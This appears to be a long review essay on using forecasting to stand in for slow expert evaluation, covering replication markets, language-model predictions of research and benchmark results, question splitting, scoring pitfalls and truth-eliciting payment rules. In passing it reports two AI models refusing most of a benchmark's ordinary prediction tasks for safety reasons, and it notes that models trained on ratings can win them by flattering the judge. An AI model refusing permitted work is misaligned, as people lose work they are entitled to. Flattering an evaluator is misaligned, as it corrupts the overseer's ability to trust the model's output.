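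An employer who pays assistants for good reports can read a useful document and reward whoever found it. In the 2019 trial, forecasters could tell Van Nostrand about such a document in the comments, but the payment rule still discouraged them from sharing a discovery early.

One of the organisers agreed that good questions have to fall in this middle range, and that having employees could also count as amplification as they used the term. He wasn't sure "amplification" was the best word and had considered "proliferation" instead. He still expected forecasting to have some advantages, because people can see the current combined forecast, compete with each other and learn from the results. A standard process also produces statistics on everyone's accuracy, which an organiser can use to improve it. He thought online forecasting would be relatively expensive in the short term.

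Forecasts are also easier to combine than reports, because software can average 100 predictions instantly. However, the judge loses the explanations that make a report useful.

Another commenter proposed a practical test for calling a method "amplification". It should produce equally good results for less money or time, or better results for the same amount, and this should remain true as the number of questions grows. The 2019 trial failed this test because its forecasts cost more than the judge's research and provided less information. Eight of the ten claims were audited, so the trial barely tested whether the method could cover more questions than the judge could. To settle how the method compares with delegation, someone would need to give both the same budget and a few hundred questions.

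### When a new experiment settles the question

It is harder for forecasters to influence the verdict when it comes from an experiment. To *replicate* a study, researchers repeat it with new participants and see whether they get the same result. This can take months and cost a lot, so forecasts that identified unreliable studies would be valuable.

In *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research* (2015), Anna Dreber and colleagues had psychologists trade shares that paid $1 if a particular study replicated. They counted a final price above 50 cents as a forecast that the study would replicate. By that measure, the market was right about 29 of the 41 studies whose replications were finished (71%). The traders' answers to a survey before the market opened were right 58% of the time.

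Only 16 of the 41 studies replicated, so always predicting failure would have been correct for 25 of them, or 61%. The market did better than that, but the survey didn't. The average market price of about 55 cents implied that about 23 studies would replicate. Traders could tell which studies were more doubtful, but they were too optimistic about the group as a whole.

Michael Gordon and colleagues combined this project with three others in *Predicting replicability* (2021), for a total of 103 findings in the social and behavioural sciences. About half replicated, and the markets predicted 73% of the outcomes correctly. The correlation with the outcomes was 0.58 for market prices and 0.56 for average survey answers. The market's advantage over a survey nearly disappeared in this larger sample, so an organiser with a small budget may get most of the benefit of a market by asking people for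 probabilities.

The original studies' p-values, which measure how surprising a result would be if there were no real effect, also helped predict which findings would replicate. Forecasters may therefore have done well partly by noticing weak statistical evidence. Their forecasts are just as useful either way, but a simple formula might provide some of the same information without forecasters.

In 2019, DARPA, the American military's research agency, began a programme called SCORE that tried to extend these methods to thousands of papers. One team ran surveys and markets on 3,000 claims, knowing that other researchers would test only a small share of them. This resembled Gooen's method, with new experiments and analyses as the audits. In the programme's main replication study, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, about half of 164 papers replicated.

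Forecasting was harder in a SCORE study of new research on Covid-19. In *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2024), Alexandru Marcoci and colleagues asked groups to discuss 100 claims, and researchers then ran 29 new replications. Groups with experience of the task classified 61% of the tested claims correctly, and beginners 69%. The difference could easily have been chance, so experience gave no clear advantage when the subject was new to everyone.

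Replication forecasts are the best evidence that groups of people can predict the result of a slow check on research. However, whether a study replicates is only one of the questions our paper reviewer would ask. A study can replicate and still be trivial, or measure something other than what its authors claim.

### Can language models predict research results?

People need to be paid for each forecast, while a model can predict the results of thousands of studies cheaply. Researchers have begun testing how well models do this, but they have to make sure that the results weren't in a model's training data and that the model can't find the paper online.

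Park, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, asked models to predict scores on AI benchmarks, from 0 to 100. The models received a description of a benchmark and of how researchers had tested a particular model on it, without the benchmark's name or any results. For papers from 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 was off by 14.6 points on average, compared with 23.0 points for always predicting the average score.

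On a smaller set of questions, human experts' predictions were off by 19.6 points and GPT-5's by 13.6. GPT-5's confidence also gave some indication of its accuracy, since its average error fell to 9.9 points on its most confident predictions.

To check for leaked answers, Park and colleagues compared papers that came out before and after the end of GPT-5's training data. The average error was 14.7 points on the earlier papers and 14.6 on the later ones. On new papers that search engines had not yet indexed, it was 14.0 points. If GPT-5's predictions had mostly come from results in its training data, the error should have been noticeably higher on the newer papers.

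*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tested whether models could tell which of two research ideas would work better, such as two ways of getting around a chatbot's safety training. Standard models, including OpenAI's o3, did no better than guessing, even when they could search for related papers. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on thousands of earlier comparisons chose correctly for 29 of 45 pairs of ideas about language processing, while groups of human experts chose correctly for 22.

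The human experts did about as well as chance, but this isn't a strong test of careful judgement because each group of five spent a little over 45 minutes in total on a prediction, or about nine minutes per person. The trained model was 77% accurate on a much larger set of published ideas. Its accuracy fell to 64% on unpublished ideas, which is still high enough to be useful.

Experiments in the natural sciences have been harder to predict. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) collected 405 questions about experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Models answered between 14% and 26% of them correctly, and human experts about 20%. Background information chosen by experts raised the models' accuracy by about three percentage points on average, but information the models produced for themselves often lowered it.

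The experts were much better than the models at recognising which results they could predict. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on outcomes they considered unpredictable without an experiment to about 80% on those they considered predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% regardless of how predictable they rated an outcome.

This difference matters more than the overall scores. Suppose a laboratory plans 100 experiments and an expert calls ten of the results predictable. The laboratory could skip those ten experiments, rely on the predictions instead, and expect eight to be correct. If a model had picked the ten, it could expect only two correct predictions. A reviewer faces the same problem when deciding which papers she can safely leave to forecasters.

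Sehwag and colleagues tried to prevent leaks by using only papers published after March 2025. This works only for models whose training data ends before then, and some of the models they tested came out late in 2025. Any remaining leaks should have raised the models' scores, so the low scores are still informative.

| Work | What had to be predicted | Models | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | A benchmark score from 0 to 100 | Average error of 13.6 points | Average error of 19.6 points |
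| *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* | Which of two AI research ideas works better | 64% correct after special training | 49% correct |
| Sehwag and colleagues | Results of experiments in natural science | 14–26% correct | About 20% correct |

### Newer models and unpublished experiments

More recent models have had more time and better tools, but their predictions are still limited. *Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave models up to eight hours, with calculations and web searches allowed, to rank laboratory experiments by their predicted results. In one task, they ranked 13 versions of a chemical reaction that differed only in one additive by how much product each would yield.

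A perfect ranking scores 1, and random rankings average 0. On the 100 public tasks, the best system scored 0.478 and the worst 0.227. If the results and predictions follow bell curves, the best system put about two-thirds of pairs in the right order, and the worst about 58%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took almost five times as long at its highest effort setting as at its medium one, but its predictions were no better.

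Tu and colleagues removed details that would identify the original studies, monitored the models' web searches and screened the results. They also included 16 tasks based on unpublished experiments. Twelve of the 13 systems did significantly better than chance on these tasks, which is strong evidence that the models weren't only finding or remembering answers.

The public scores may understate how well the models would do on typical experiments. The researchers excluded results that only rose or fell as one ingredient changed, and they used GPT-6 Astra's performance in early tests to help choose tasks of suitable difficulty. Two of Anthropic's models refused most of their tasks for safety reasons, so their scores cover fewer experiments.

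The models' predictions correlated more strongly with each other (0.52 on average) than with the measured results (0.33). Many of the predictions relied on the same simple assumptions, such as that more of some property would always give a better result.

This is a problem for anyone who hopes to replace a crowd of human forecasters with a crowd of models. As a rough calculation, if 13 equally good systems had these correlations, their average prediction would have a correlation of about 0.44 with the real results, compared with about 0.78 if their errors were independent. Adding more models of the same kind would barely help, because the correlation could never get above 0.46.

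### Predicting which research will matter

A reviewer also has to judge how important a paper is, which no single experiment can settle. Ai2's *PreScience* (2026) addresses this question more directly by testing whether models can forecast how AI research will develop. Given the papers available at one time, models predict which researchers will work together, which earlier papers they will use, what they will write and how often others will cite it.

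The models learned from papers published up to October 2024 and made predictions about the following year. The data left out later information, such as citations a paper hadn't yet received. Given a future paper's authors and main references, GPT-5 wrote a title and abstract that scored about 5.6 out of 10 for similarity to the real ones. A simple rule based on how often two people had written papers together predicted future teams better than the more complex methods did.

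Ai2 also had models simulate a year of research, adding each month's invented papers to the literature for the next month. Each invented paper differed from earlier work about as much as a real one would, but the papers became increasingly alike. The simulated teams and their reading were more varied than real ones, so the loss of variety came from the model's writing.

Citations are only a rough measure of importance, and even these were hard to predict. The largest errors were on highly cited papers, the ones a reviewer would most want to find. The organisers of the 2019 trial had described a similar danger using the example of an investor who rejects 99 of every 100 start-ups. Forecasters who always predict rejection will be right 99% of the time, but will miss the one company that might earn more than all the investor's other choices combined.

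## Does splitting a question make a forecast better?

Most of the people and models in those studies forecast each result as a whole. They could instead have split each question into parts, forecast those and combined the answers, which is factored cognition applied to forecasting. Forecasting is a good place to test splitting because, once the outcomes are known, researchers can check which method came closer without having to judge the reasoning.

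Forecasters split questions in three main ways. They multiply estimated quantities, combine the probabilities of events that must all happen, or look for early events that would indicate the likely outcome.

### Multiplying quantities

In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) ask how many copies a new magazine about raising exotic animals would sell in a year. Most people would say they have no idea, but they would probably agree that the number is between 1,000 and 100 million.

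Someone could split this question by starting with the number of households in the country and estimating three shares. The figures here are invented.

| Part | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Households in the country | 50 million |
| Share that keep an exotic animal | 1% |
| Share of those that hear about the magazine | 20% |
| Share of those that subscribe | 10% |

Multiplying these gives 10,000 subscribers, or 120,000 copies a year for a monthly magazine.

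Suppose the number of households is known, but each of the three shares is typically wrong by a factor of two. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, as they did in the bus-driver estimate, and the total will typically be wrong by a factor of 2 to the power √3, or about 3.3. If all three errors are in the same direction, the total will be wrong by a factor of eight. That could easily happen here, because someone who overrates the public's interest in exotic animals may overestimate every share.

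So even with independent errors, splitting helps only if a direct guess would be wrong by more than a factor of 3.3. A direct guess about the magazine probably would be. But someone who already knows a quantity to within a factor of two would do better to guess it directly.

MacGregor and Armstrong tested this with 280 people who answered advertisements in a university newspaper in Oregon. They randomly assigned people to estimate quantities directly or to estimate the parts. They measured errors as ratios, so an estimate of twice or half the true value has an error of 2. The table lists the ten quantities in order of how far off people's direct estimates were.

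| Quantity (for the United States, except wheat) | Average error, direct | Average error, split |
|---|---|---|
| Number of presidents | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Immigrants from Argentina per year | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Bank failures in 1993 | 10.4 | 19.5 |
| Men's trousers made per year | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Athletic shoes made per year | 20.0 | 15.8 |
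| Area of the country | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| World wheat production | 45.7 | 6.9 |
| Car accidents per year | 93.3 | 1.9 |

Splitting the question improved all five of the estimates that people got most wrong by guessing directly, although the gains for trousers and shoes could easily have been due to chance. It improved only one of the other five. The worst failure was the question about Argentine immigrants. People disagreed about each part as much as about the total, so the parts were no easier to estimate and splitting only added more chances for error.

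Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975) had been more optimistic, concluding in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments* that splitting usually helps and is unlikely to do harm. MacGregor and Armstrong later re-examined a 1988 study and found that splitting reduced the typical error from 99 to 3 on six questions with very large, uncertain answers, but raised it from 1.8 to 2.3 on five questions with smaller answers that people broadly agreed on.

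In *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, MacGregor (2001) recommends splitting a question only when people can estimate the parts more accurately or more confidently than the whole. He also suggests splitting the same question in several ways and combining the results, which should help if the errors in each split have different causes.

These are good experiments, but they used facts from almanacs instead of future events, and participants couldn't look anything up. A 2006 review by Lawrence and colleagues, quoted by the blogger niplav (2024), found surprisingly little research on whether splitting improves forecasts. Only a few studies had compared split forecasts with those of a control group that forecast the whole. Some of those showed gains, but they involved extending a series of numbers, such as monthly sales, which is quite different from forecasting whether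 an event will happen.

### Chains of conditions

For an event that needs several other things to happen first, forecasters can multiply probabilities:

P(A, B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B).

Suppose five countries have agreed new fishing rules, which take effect once all five ratify a treaty. A forecaster thinks each country, considered by itself, is 80% likely to ratify. Multiplying these figures gives

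0.8⁵ ≈ 33%.

But the formula asks for the chance that the second country ratifies *given that the first one has*. The same things probably influence all five governments, such as the price of fish and pressure from voters. If one ratifies, the forecaster might think each of the others is 95% likely to follow, which gives

0.8 × 0.95⁴ ≈ 65%.

Treating the countries as independent nearly halved the forecast. The chain also assumes that the treaty is the only way to bring in the rules. If ratification fails, there might be a 30% chance that the governments adopt the same rules without a treaty. The chance that the rules take effect is then

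0.65 + 0.35 × 0.30 ≈ 76%.

Small errors in each probability matter more as the chain gets longer. Ten links at 90% each multiply to 35%, while ten at 95% multiply to 60%, and few people can reliably tell 90% from 95%. According to niplav, several critics, including Yudkowsky, argue that such chains reliably make events look less likely than they are.

Adding alternative routes can cause the opposite mistake. If a forecaster lists 39 independent ways for something to happen and gives each a 25% chance, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.75³⁹, or about 99.999%. *CHAIN* (2026) describes a forecasting system that applied this kind of formula to 39 causal chains and got 99.999%, although its language model had estimated 60%. The system combined the two figures to reach 84%. The event did happen, but the 39 chains almost certainly share many assumptions, so they don't justify near-certainty.

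### Trees of early indicators

*Superforecasting* (2015), by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner, also advises readers to break hard problems into ones they can answer. The advice draws on the habits of the best performers in forecasting tournaments. But those people also did many other things well, such as revising their forecasts often, so their success doesn't show how much splitting contributed.

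According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition*, Tetlock and Peter Scoblic also suggested writing clusters of smaller questions whose answers would give early signs of which long-term future is coming.

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a Forecasting Research Institute paper co-authored by Tetlock, turns this idea into a procedure. An interviewer asks an expert for the probability of a distant outcome, then asks which earlier events would change that probability most. Each event becomes a branch of the tree.

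A useful indicator has to be reasonably likely as well as important. Say a forecaster gives the distant outcome a 10% chance. One indicator is 20% likely, and would raise the forecast to 30% if it happened and lower it to 5% if it didn't. On average, learning the answer would move the forecast by

0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 5 = 8 percentage points.

Another indicator would raise the forecast to 90% if it happened, but the chance of that is only one in a thousand. Learning whether it happened would therefore move the forecast by less than 0.2 percentage points on average. McCaslin and colleagues' measure, the *value of information*, likewise depends on both how much an answer would change the forecast and how likely that answer is.

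They tried the method on the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 21 experts and three forecasters with excellent records, and wrote 75 questions based on the interviews. Eight skilled forecasters then estimated how much the answer to each question would change their minds. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those based on the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting websites (*p* = 0.025). Knowing the answer to the best interview-based question would remove about 6.3% of the forecasters' uncertainty, compared with 0.28% for the best popular question.

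This doesn't show that the trees make forecasts more accurate, though it is encouraging for anyone who has to choose what to forecast. The measure depends on how much people *expect* to change their minds, and they made some of these estimates in under a minute. The popular questions were also easy to beat, because nobody wrote them to serve as indicators. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking, as questions start to resolve in 2030, whether forecasters update as they said they would.

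### Language models and sub-questions

Interviews and question writing made the trees laborious to build, but a language model can split a question in seconds. Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, built an influential early system that searched for information, generated forecasts and combined them. On average, it came close to the combined forecast of people on competitive forecasting websites. *Reasoning and Tools for Human-Level Forecasting* (2024) describes a system in which some models did the high-level reasoning and assigned smaller tasks to others.

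Systems that split questions now usually work in these steps:

1. A model writes a few sub-questions or lists the main factors.
2. It searches the web for evidence on each one.
3. It estimates a probability for each sub-question, or how much each factor should change the forecast.
4. It combines these into a forecast for the original question.
5. The system may repeat the process several times and average the results.

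The system in *ForecastCompass* (2026) lists up to five factors and, for each, a reasoning mistake to avoid. The one in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) starts with a base probability and adjusts it for one factor at a time, so a reader can see where the final number came from.

Researchers usually score these systems by their average squared error, called the *Brier score*, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

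Newer models have generally scored better. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) tested several on 1,499 questions about events in late 2025. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.179, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.149 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.134, where lower is better. Both companies have since released newer models. About 29% of the events happened, so using that figure as every forecast would have scored 0.207.

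How these systems compare with people is less clear. Metaculus, a forecasting website that runs contests between people and bots, headlined its results for early 2025 "Pro Forecasters Crush Bots". *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) described the best systems as competitive with expert human forecasters, but its own experiment included no human forecasters. The experiment used ForecastBench, a regularly updated set of yes-or-no questions from prediction markets and public data, on which GPT-5.1 with web search scored 0.152.

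### Does the improvement come from splitting?

Bosse and colleagues tested sub-questions on 500 of their questions. A model wrote three to five sub-questions for each, and GPT-5 researched and forecast them. Gemini 3 Pro then made the final forecast using all of this material. Its Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the questions, the version with sub-questions scored better 94.4% of the time. This is suggestive but just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

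The system also did more research for the sub-questions, two days after the original research. So the improvement could have come from having more, or newer, information.

Bosse and colleagues also split the score into two parts, which makes it look less likely that better reasoning explains the improvement. The forecasts became better calibrated, which means that events given a 30% chance happened closer to 30% of the time. But they became slightly worse at separating the events that happened from those that didn't. Across all the questions, the models' average forecasts were between 37% and 42%, although only 29% of the events happened. A forecaster who said 40% every time would score 0.218. Without learning anything about any particular event, they could improve this to 0.207 by saying 29% every time, which is a larger improvement than the one from sub-questions.

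This is a particular problem for tests of long chains, because multiplying probabilities lowers forecasts. Niplav had GPT-4 forecast 100 Metaculus questions, either directly or by multiplying the probabilities of a series of conditions. Niplav had expected direct forecasts to do better, but the chained ones did, with an average logarithmic score of −0.206 against −0.439, where zero is perfect. Only about 30% of yes-or-no questions on Metaculus resolve as "yes", so lower forecasts may have helped by themselves. The direct prompt also told GPT-4 to give only a number, while the chained prompt let it write out its reasoning. Niplav suggested a fairer comparison, in which the model thinks step by step without being told to split the question, and thought it slightly more likely than not that this would beat the chain.

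Yuan and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of additional questions. For each ForecastBench question, a model wrote roughly six related ones, such as whether a candidate would win by at least 5% as well as by at least 1%. GPT-5.1 forecast them all separately. The researchers then trained a smaller model to read the whole group of forecasts and the reasoning behind them and revise each forecast, and compared this method with several alternatives.

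| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in inconsistency |
|---|---|---|
| Revise using related questions and their reasoning | −9.3% | −86% |
| Revise using ten runs of the same question and their reasoning | −8.9% | −58% |
| Revise using related questions without the reasoning | −2.7% | −82% |
| Average ten runs of the same question | −6.6% | −42% |

Here "inconsistency" means how far forecasts that should add up to 100% were from doing so. Asking related questions made the forecasts much more consistent, but it did not improve accuracy more than running the same question ten times, since the difference between −9.3% and −8.9% could easily be chance. Reading the reasoning mattered much more, perhaps because each run finds different evidence.

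This is the most careful comparison of the group, but the related questions were variations on the original rather than parts of it. For example, asking whether a candidate will win by 5% doesn't break down the reasons they might win. *LEAP* (2026) describes a test that separates splitting from search by giving every method the same evidence. Several models were more accurate when they interpreted each piece of evidence separately and a fixed formula combined the results. That supports splitting up the evidence, which is a different task from finding good sub-questions.

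None of these experiments changes only whether a model splits the question, while keeping its evidence, number of runs and allowed amount of reasoning the same. The improvements seen with sub-questions could therefore come from extra research, averaging or lower probabilities.

### Do the parts agree with the whole?

Even if splitting a question doesn't improve a forecast, it can show that something is wrong with the forecast. Someone who gives the fishing rules a 70% chance when asked directly, but gets 33% by multiplying the probabilities of the parts, has a reason to look for a connection or route they missed. Forecasters can make this check immediately, but may have to wait months for the outcome.

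The check doesn't show which forecast to change. In Yuan and colleagues' example, a model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. These forecasts can't both be right, because anyone who wins by at least 5% also wins by at least 1%. The smallest correction changes both forecasts to 45%. If the true chances are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. If the true chances are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was already right and the correction makes it worse.

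On ForecastBench, making the smallest corrections improved the Brier score by 2.8%. When the researchers instead asked GPT-5.1 to make each group of forecasts consistent, it removed every contradiction but made the score 4% worse. Consistent forecasts can therefore still be wrong, and a model asked to make forecasts consistent may adjust good ones to fit bad ones. Yuan and colleagues cite earlier research in which more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate, so inconsistency is still a useful early warning of inaccuracy.

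### How scores can mislead

As with research results, the outcome of a forecasting question may be in a model's training data, or the model may find it online. Yuan and colleagues accepted only pages published and last updated before the question's release date, since an old page may have been updated with newer information. They also blocked prediction markets.

Bosse and colleagues did their research before most of the outcomes were known and saved the results, so that later models could forecast from the same material. This prevents leaks through search, but a model trained after the events could still have the outcomes in its training data. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) describes a benchmark in which models forecast from a past date and do their research inside an archive. This avoids the wait for new events, but the outcomes must still be kept out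 of both the archive and the training data.

The answer key may also contain mistakes. Bosse and colleagues used language models to decide how each question had turned out, and a human expert found four errors in a sample of 100. Questions about obscure events were especially difficult, because a minor government decision may have happened even if no report of it can be found.

Small tests often can't distinguish good forecasters from slightly worse ones. Suppose each event in a series of independent events has a 70% chance of happening. One forecaster correctly says 70% every time, and another says 60%. The first forecaster's Brier score will be better by only 0.01 on average, and it would take about 340 events for that difference to reach twice its standard error. If many of the questions depend on the same election or war, the test needs even more of them.

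Finally, a forecaster can have a decent Brier score and still give probabilities that lead to bad decisions. Suppose one says 95% for events that happen 80% of the time and 5% for events that happen 20% of the time. Their score is about 0.18, which is better than the 0.25 they would get by always saying 50%. A company uses their forecast to decide whether to spend $10,000 to prevent a possible $100,000 loss. The spending is worthwhile if the chance of the loss is above 10%. The forecaster says 5%, so the company does nothing. The chance is actually 20%, which makes the expected loss $20,000.

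## When is an accurate prediction of a verdict a reliable evaluation?

Well-calibrated forecasts can still mislead if the verdict that settles them is wrong. In Gooen's method, forecasters earn money by predicting the mark a reviewer will give a paper. That mark may differ from the one she would give after far more thought, and both may differ from the paper's real merit.

Suppose the reviewer has two biases. She adds a mark for papers from famous laboratories, but she would notice and correct this if she spent a year on each paper. She also trusts a standard measuring technique that gives misleading results, and she would keep trusting it however long she thought, because everyone in her field does.

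| Paper | Forecast | Her mark after 40 hours | Her mark after a year | Real merit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: famous laboratory, standard technique | 8 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| B: famous laboratory, new technique | 8 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| C: unknown laboratory, standard technique | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| D: unknown laboratory, new technique | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

If the forecasters put 100% on each of these marks, they get the best possible score. But their forecasts differ by an average of half a mark from what she would say after a year, and by 1.5 marks from the papers' real merit. They rank paper A joint first when it should be third. A forecaster who knew that the technique was faulty and reported the real merits would mispredict three of the four marks, and extra audits would only add to the losses.

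For some questions, the last two columns may be the same. For example, how much money a shorter journey is worth depends on what people value, and there may be no better answer than the one they would reach after careful thought. But whether a measuring technique works is a matter of fact, and a whole field can be wrong about it for decades.

### What forecasts have in their favour

The reviewer's biases would do just as much damage if she marked every paper herself. She can't mark them all, so the realistic alternatives to forecasting are to skim the papers or leave most of them unmarked, and forecasts have some advantages over both.

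The audits give forecasters a track record of accuracy and calibration. Forecasts also cost little to spread widely. *[Part 1] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* suggests that work of 10% of the quality at 1% of the cost could still be worthwhile as a first filter, and that this filter would also show which claims need a senior researcher.

The reviewer can also spend much longer on each verdict. With 2,000 hours a year, she could do fifty audits of 40 hours or ten of 200. If the differences between her marks and the forecasts have a standard deviation of one mark, as in the earlier example, fifty audits estimate the average mark for the whole field with a standard error of 0.14, and ten with a standard error of 0.32. The ten long audits give the better estimate if they remove a bias of more than about 0.3 marks. Her preference for famous laboratories adds half a mark on average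 in the table, so the longer audits would be better, though they wouldn't help with the faulty technique.

### When judge and forecasters share a bias

The organisers of the 2019 trial proposed asking forecasters to predict the judge's score and also give their own. For example, a forecaster might expect paper A to get an 8 but think it deserves a 5. Someone who predicts the judge well and still disagrees with her is worth listening to, because they probably understand her reasoning and may know something she doesn't.

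This requires few resources, but the audits settle only the first number, so nobody earns anything for working hard on the second. A person can also be good at predicting the judge and still have foolish opinions. The organisers also suggested using several judges and scoring each on how well they predict their own verdict after more research. That would expose the bias towards famous laboratories, but it wouldn't expose the faulty technique if all the judges trusted it. To find errors that all the judges share, an organiser needs some cases with an independent answer, such as papers whose replications have finished but aren't yet public.

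Choosing a judge who makes different mistakes from the forecasters also helps. In the study by Shi and colleagues, the correlation in errors was 0.60 between two language models, Sonnet and Gemini, and 0.41 between people and models. A human judge is therefore a more independent check on a model's predictions than a second model would be.

Using that independence is harder. Always picking the right answer when either the people or Sonnet had it would have given 78.0% accuracy, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. Shi and colleagues tried rules for choosing between the human answer and the model's in 260 different set-ups. Even the best rule for each set-up was on average 0.3 percentage points worse than always using the more accurate source. A judge with different biases is of limited use when nobody can tell whose answer to trust on a particular case.

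### When forecasters influence the verdict

Forecasts can also come true because forecasters' comments change the judge's mind, as could have happened in the 2019 trial. The audit then appears to confirm the forecasts, and the forecasters' track record looks better than it should.

The organiser could measure this by withholding the comments in a random half of the audits. If her marks are closer to the forecasts when she reads the comments, the comments are influencing her. That influence may be good, since the comments may contain things she would have missed. To find out, she could examine a few papers from each half for 200 hours and see which half's original marks were closer to her new ones. People with no forecasts at stake could also do the research she reads.

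A model trained on ratings of its own answers can earn higher ratings by flattering the judge. A forecaster who submits only a number can't flatter her if she doesn't see it until she has reached her verdict. Prediction loses this advantage if the same model also writes the summary she reads.

### Important questions and unusual cases

The questions that are easiest to delegate to forecasters may matter least. *[Part 1] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* contrasts two examples. People could forecast a judge's estimate of the benefit to future philanthropists of saving in index funds. But the question of which new ideas could reliably improve the long-term future has no list of answers to assign probabilities to.

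Suppose an organisation has 90 easy questions worth one unit each and ten hard ones worth 50 each. Perfect forecasts on all the easy questions provide 15% of the total value. But if the judge used to spend four hours on each easy question, she now has 360 hours for the hard ones, or 36 more hours for each. The objection is therefore strongest when an organisation counts the forecasts as a success but doesn't have the judge spend the time saved on the hard questions.

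Rare failures are harder to deal with. If forecasters make a terrible mistake on one paper in 1,000, a hundred random audits have only about a 10% chance of including one. Even if all hundred audits find no such mistake, the failure rate could plausibly be as high as 3%. The organiser can audit unusual papers more often and adjust the payments to match, but only if it can recognise them. A good record on last year's papers is also weak evidence about next year's if authors have learned what forecasters look for.

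These limits also apply to models. Arora, Wei and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) worked with 262 physicians to build *HealthBench*, a test of how well models answer health questions. They used GPT-4.1 to judge whether answers met the physicians' criteria, and it agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other. This is good evidence that a model can stand in for an expert on narrow questions with written criteria. But agreement doesn't show that the judgements are correct, because physicians may have been taught the same mistake and the model may have copied it.

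### Paying for surprising answers

Some questions will never have a verdict to predict, such as how many deaths a policy would have prevented if a government had adopted it. Others take too long to resolve, which is why *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) proposes testing forecasters on how well they predict each other's judgements. The organiser then has to pay people by comparing their answers with other people's. Rewarding agreement alone would encourage everyone to give the answer they expect to be popular.

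Drazen Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum*, published in 2004, asks each person for their own answer and for the share of people they expect to choose each answer. An answer's score is

log₂(actual share ÷ average predicted share),

where the average is a geometric mean. Answers that are more common than people predicted therefore earn a positive score.

Suppose a survey asks whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but 65% say yes. They expect nearly everyone to agree with them. Those who know better also expect most people to say yes, because they know the mistake is common. If the average prediction is 75% yes and 25% no, "no" is more common than predicted and scores log₂(0.35 ÷ 0.25) ≈ 0.49, while "yes" scores −0.21. *Surprising Popularity* describes using this pattern to pick the answer most likely to be true, without the organiser having to learn the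 truth.

Prelec's theorem is about honesty, though, and it relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about everyone else's. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* (Weaver and Prelec, 2013) gives the example of people who have exaggerated their tax deductions. These people think such exaggeration is more common than others do, so they expect "yes" to be more common than the group predicts and do best by admitting it.

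Weaver and Prelec asked 133 people which of 72 names and terms they recognised. A third of the items were invented. Some participants were promised $25 if their truth-serum scores were in the top third, while others could win $25 only by chance. The people with an incentive to be honest claimed to recognise fewer of the invented items, even when they could earn ten cents for every item they said they recognised.

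This is strong evidence that the method discourages exaggeration, but the participants already knew whether they recognised a name, so it doesn't show that a crowd can find an answer that none of its members has. The theorem also assumes that people start with the same beliefs and update them perfectly, which Weaver and Prelec consider unlikely in real data. Honesty is also only one of the stable outcomes. If everyone reversed the meaning of "yes" and "no" in both their answers and their predictions, they would all get the same scores.

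The truth serum might help with the faulty technique if 10% of researchers distrust the technique but researchers predict, on average, that only 4% do. The sceptics' answer would then score about 1.3. But a group of cranks would score just as well if people underestimated its size by the same factor.

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) uses Prelec's score as a training reward to discourage language models from telling users what they want to hear. It scores each response within a population of 64. If one model wrote all 64, they may share its mistakes, and an error that every response contains won't stand out.

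### Predicting another team

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) uses people with good forecasting records. The organiser divides them into two teams that can't communicate, and pays each person according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median. If everyone expects the other team to look for the truth, each person does best by predicting the truth. *Mantic Monday 11/15* calls the most accurate answer a Schelling point, an answer people choose because they expect others to choose it.

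Forecasters who are rewarded for matching each other can also settle on a lazy answer. In Karger and colleagues' example, Anna, Bob and Charlie forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero without doing any work, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious modelling. If each expects the others to give one of these answers, nobody gains by giving a different one. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious modelling, they have to do it too to match her answer.

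To test the method, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people to forecast ten quantities, such as oil prices and Covid-19 cases, for the end of June 2021. They offered one group prizes for predicting the real outcomes (the Brier group), another group prizes for predicting the forecasts of a panel of elite "superforecasters", and a third group prizes by lottery. The table shows each group's median error on a standardised scale, where lower is better.

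| What determined the prize | Error of the central forecast | Error of the whole range |
|---|---|---|
| A lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| The real outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| The superforecasters' answers | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| The real outcomes (superforecasters only) | −0.87 | −0.82 |

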